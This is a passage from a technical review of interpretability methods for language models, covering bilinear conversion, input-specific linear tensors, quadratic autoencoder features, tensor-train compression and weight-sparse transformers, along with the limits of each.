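The bilinear versions beat the untouched original only because fine-tuning also adapted them to FineWeb, which differs from TinyLlama's original training text, so the fair comparison is with the fine-tuned original. After nearly five times as much fine-tuning, the bilinear model's loss was still 0.06 higher, equivalent to choosing among 6 per cent more equally likely tokens. Its loss was still falling, while the fine-tuned original had stopped improving. The conversion takes little training, since 500 million tokens are less than 0.02 per cent of the 3 trillion used to train TinyLlama.

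Each converted feed-forward layer has exact interaction matrices that hold for any vector entering the layer, but they describe the converted model rather than the original. Pearce and colleagues warn that the conversion may alter the model's knowledge and circuits in unpredictable ways, and recommend using and studying the bilinear version. They did not analyse the converted TinyLlama, which still has softmax and normalization. Even without these, following eigenvectors back through all the layers would be impossible, because each eigenvector in one layer leads to a full set in the layer below. With 22 layers and 2,048 dimensions, there would be about 10⁷³ eigenvectors.

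### A different tensor for every input

Atad and colleagues leave the trained model unchanged. They run it on a text X and then hold fixed everything that made the calculation nonlinear: the attention weights, the divisors in the normalization, and the factor by which each activation function rescaled its input. With these numbers fixed, every layer is linear. Multiplying the layers together gives one tensor T_X, and apart from constant terms the model's output is

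F(X) = T_X X.

Each entry of the tensor measures how much one entry of an input token's vector contributes to one entry of an output vector. For a text of 128 tokens and vectors with 768 entries, the tensor has (128 × 768)² entries, or about 10 billion. Memory limited the experiments to models with about a billion parameters.

The equation is exact for X, but a different text gives a different tensor. For example, at x = 3 the function x² can be written as 3 · x, with the first factor fixed at 3. At x = 3.1, the fixed version gives 9.3 instead of 9.61. The fixed factor also differs from the function's slope at x = 3, which is 6. Similarly, the tensor divides up the output for one text but doesn't reliably show how the output would respond to a small change in the input.

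Atad and colleagues prove a limit on the error for a changed text X + ε:

‖T_X(X + ε) − F(X + ε)‖ ≤ ‖T_X‖ ‖ε‖ + ‖F(X + ε) − F(X)‖.

This guarantee is weak because the last term is the full change in the model's output, which is also the error from predicting no change at all. The limit is therefore never lower than the error of that simplest guess, though the actual error can be.

The experiments give more support. In one test, Atad and colleagues masked the tokens that the tensor ranked as most important and measured how much the model's final internal state changed. On the image transformer DeiT-Base, the better of two tensor rankings scored 0.82, while eight other ways of combining attention matrices scored below 0.6. For the language model BERT on film reviews, the corresponding scores were 0.158 and below 0.09. Results were less clear for models that generate text, such as Pythia-1B.

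They also averaged the tensors of three sentences that express the same relation, such as where people in different jobs work, and applied the average to new examples. For most relations, the average reproduced Pythia-1B's answer more often than an earlier linear method did. For some, such as the typical age of people in an occupation, both methods performed close to chance. The average can therefore carry over to similar sentences, but how far it does has to be tested.

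### Fitting quadratic features to activations

Sparse autoencoders normally describe a model's activity as a sum of directions. Dooms and Gauderis (2025) replaced the directions with quadratic features in *Finding Manifolds With Bilinear Autoencoders*. Their later paper, *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds*, applies these features to Qwen 3.5, an ordinary language model with 0.8 billion parameters.

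If x is the vector of activations at one token, a quadratic feature has the value xᵀWx, where W is a symmetric matrix. The autoencoder is trained to reconstruct the products of all pairs of activations, xxᵀ, instead of x itself. If the model represents a family of related concepts as points on a circle, an ordinary autoencoder may need several directions to cover it. A single quadratic feature, (v₁ · x)² + (v₂ · x)², where v₁ and v₂ span the circle's plane, can measure how much of x lies in that plane. As with the eigenvectors of a bilinear layer, x and −x give the same value.

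Dooms and colleagues compared features made from a single square with features that combine several squares. The combined features reconstructed the activations better in all the layers tested, and five dimensions captured most of these features well. One feature responds to references to the USA, with small clusters for the separate tokens in "U.S.". Another distinguishes uses of "in" by whether a time or a place follows. These are selected examples, and the paper does not test whether removing a feature changes the model's behaviour as expected, leaving that to future work.

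The features also depend on the training settings. Between autoencoders that differed only in the strength of their sparsity penalty, individual features agreed by 15 to 50 per cent, while the overall subspaces agreed by more than 90 per cent at similar strengths. The space is better determined than any particular set of axes for it, as with the internal indices of a tensor network.

A quadratic feature's response to every possible vector can be calculated exactly from the autoencoder's weights. But the autoencoder was fitted to a sample of Qwen's activations and reconstructs them imperfectly, so its features could miss activity that an unusual input produces. The method also describes what is present at one layer, not how the next layer uses it.

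### Compressing weights into tensor trains

A tensor train can also replace a single weight matrix. Hamreras, Singh and Orús (2025), in *Tensorization is a powerful but underexplored tool for compression and interpretability*, give the example of a 1,000 × 1,000 matrix. Splitting the row number and the column number into three decimal digits each turns the matrix into a tensor with six indices. Three small tensors, one for each pair of row and column digits, can then approximate it. With a bond dimension of 20, they hold 2,000 + 40,000 + 2,000 = 44,000 numbers instead of a million.

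Such compression works on real language models. *A Practical Tensor-Network Compression Pipeline for Production-Scale Large Language Models* (2026) reports that CompactifAI removed about 70 per cent of the parameters of LLaMA-2 7B. Combined with quantization, which stores each number less precisely, it cut memory use by about 93 per cent and lost a few per cent in accuracy. The reported speed-up was only 1.25-fold, and only in some settings. *Tensor Methods for Language Models* proposes a measure of this gap between theoretical savings and actual speed-up. *Compressing Transformer Language Models via Matrix Product Operator Decomposition* (2026) reports that a tiny model that predicts characters kept over 97 per cent of its accuracy with weight matrices 5 to 13 times smaller.

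Hamreras and colleagues argue that compression also helps interpretability. A tensor train processes its input in steps, so one can inspect the values on its bonds partway through a layer, where an ordinary layer has nothing to inspect. (Singh and Orús work at Multiverse Computing, which sells this kind of compression.)

Their own experiment gives little evidence that these values are easier to understand. They trained an MNIST classifier with a tensor-train layer whose bond had 32 values. For each value, they took the 100 images that activated it most strongly in one direction and calculated what share showed the same digit. The share averaged 83 per cent, compared with 93 per cent in a control network with an ordinary 32-unit layer in the same place. Both networks classified about 98 per cent of test images correctly.

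A second analysis counted how many digits each bond value responds to. In one trained network, all 32 values responded to at least two digits when the threshold was one standard deviation from the average across digits. When the threshold was two standard deviations, every value that still responded did so to only one digit. The stricter threshold nearly forces this result, because two of ten digits can't both be more than two standard deviations above the average. The figures for the control network were almost the same.

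Hamreras and colleagues accept that bond values are not inherently more selective. They now base their case on the extra places to look and the many equivalent ways of writing the same layer. But this second advantage, known as gauge freedom, also makes individual bond values arbitrary. The split into digits is arbitrary too, as in the MERA of Hallam and colleagues, so the levels of a tree or MERA built on it would not correspond to scales in the text.

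The Cauchy–Schwarz bound on the error from truncating weights holds for a single compressed layer, whatever its input. But softmax and the other nonlinear functions remain, so compression doesn't make the whole model easier to analyse algebraically. The meaning of the bond values is known only for the images that were tested.

### Weight-sparse transformers

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI took a different approach to building an interpretable transformer. They kept softmax and the usual nonlinear functions, but after each training step they set all but the largest entries of every weight matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero, so each neuron has few connections for a person to trace.

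They tested the models on 20 simple tasks in Python, such as closing a string with the right kind of quotation mark. For each task they searched for the smallest set of components, or circuit, that could do it with all others fixed at their average activity. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with the same training loss. The quotation-mark circuit has 12 components and 9 connections. One neuron detects an opening quote, another records its type, and an attention head copies the type to the end of the string. Removing the circuits badly damaged performance on the tasks.

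The main drawback of sparse models is that they need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of similar ability, both in training and in use. That is far more than the extra computation Riggs found for bilinear transformers. Gao and colleagues also had difficulty going beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the models interpretable, and they don't expect such models to match the best ordinary ones. Each circuit took about a day of work to explain. The explanations apply to the tasks examined, but some components have other roles elsewhere in the training data.

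To study ordinary dense models, the researchers trained sparse models alongside existing dense ones and connected each pair with "bridges", learned maps that translate the activity of one model into that of the other at each layer. The training aimed to make combinations of sparse and dense layers still predict text well. The researchers then changed a component of a sparse model that records the type of quotation mark, and translated the change into the dense model. The dense model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quote. A similar test, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, had a weaker effect.

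Both tests used a four-layer dense model. They show that the translated direction influences the dense model's answer, but not that the model computes it with the same circuit. Gao and colleagues suggest training bridged models on narrow but important behaviour, such as deception, instead of trying to explain a large model completely.

### Do results from small multilinear models transfer?

One argument for using multilinear transformers as test beds is that they have the same overall layout as ordinary transformers and, in the sizes tested so far, perform almost as well. Riggs also considers them the easier case and thinks researchers should solve it first.

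That argument works better for failures than for successes. A method may succeed on a bilinear layer because a table of pairs describes the layer completely, and no such table completely describes a SwiGLU layer. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues see the greatest difficulty in mechanisms that span several layers. Similar performance doesn't show that findings carry over, since two models can predict text equally well by different means. Larger models raise a further doubt. Gao and colleagues point out that more capable models may perform complex tasks in ways that have no simple description, and a multilinear design wouldn't prevent that.

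Researchers could test for transfer the way Gao and colleagues did in the bracket experiment, where they found a mechanism in an interpretable model, used it to predict an unexpected mistake, and then found the same mistake in ordinary models. The new test would use a multilinear transformer and a SwiGLU model trained on the same text. A shared mistake wouldn't prove that the two models use the same mechanism, but it would be better evidence than their similar architecture or loss.
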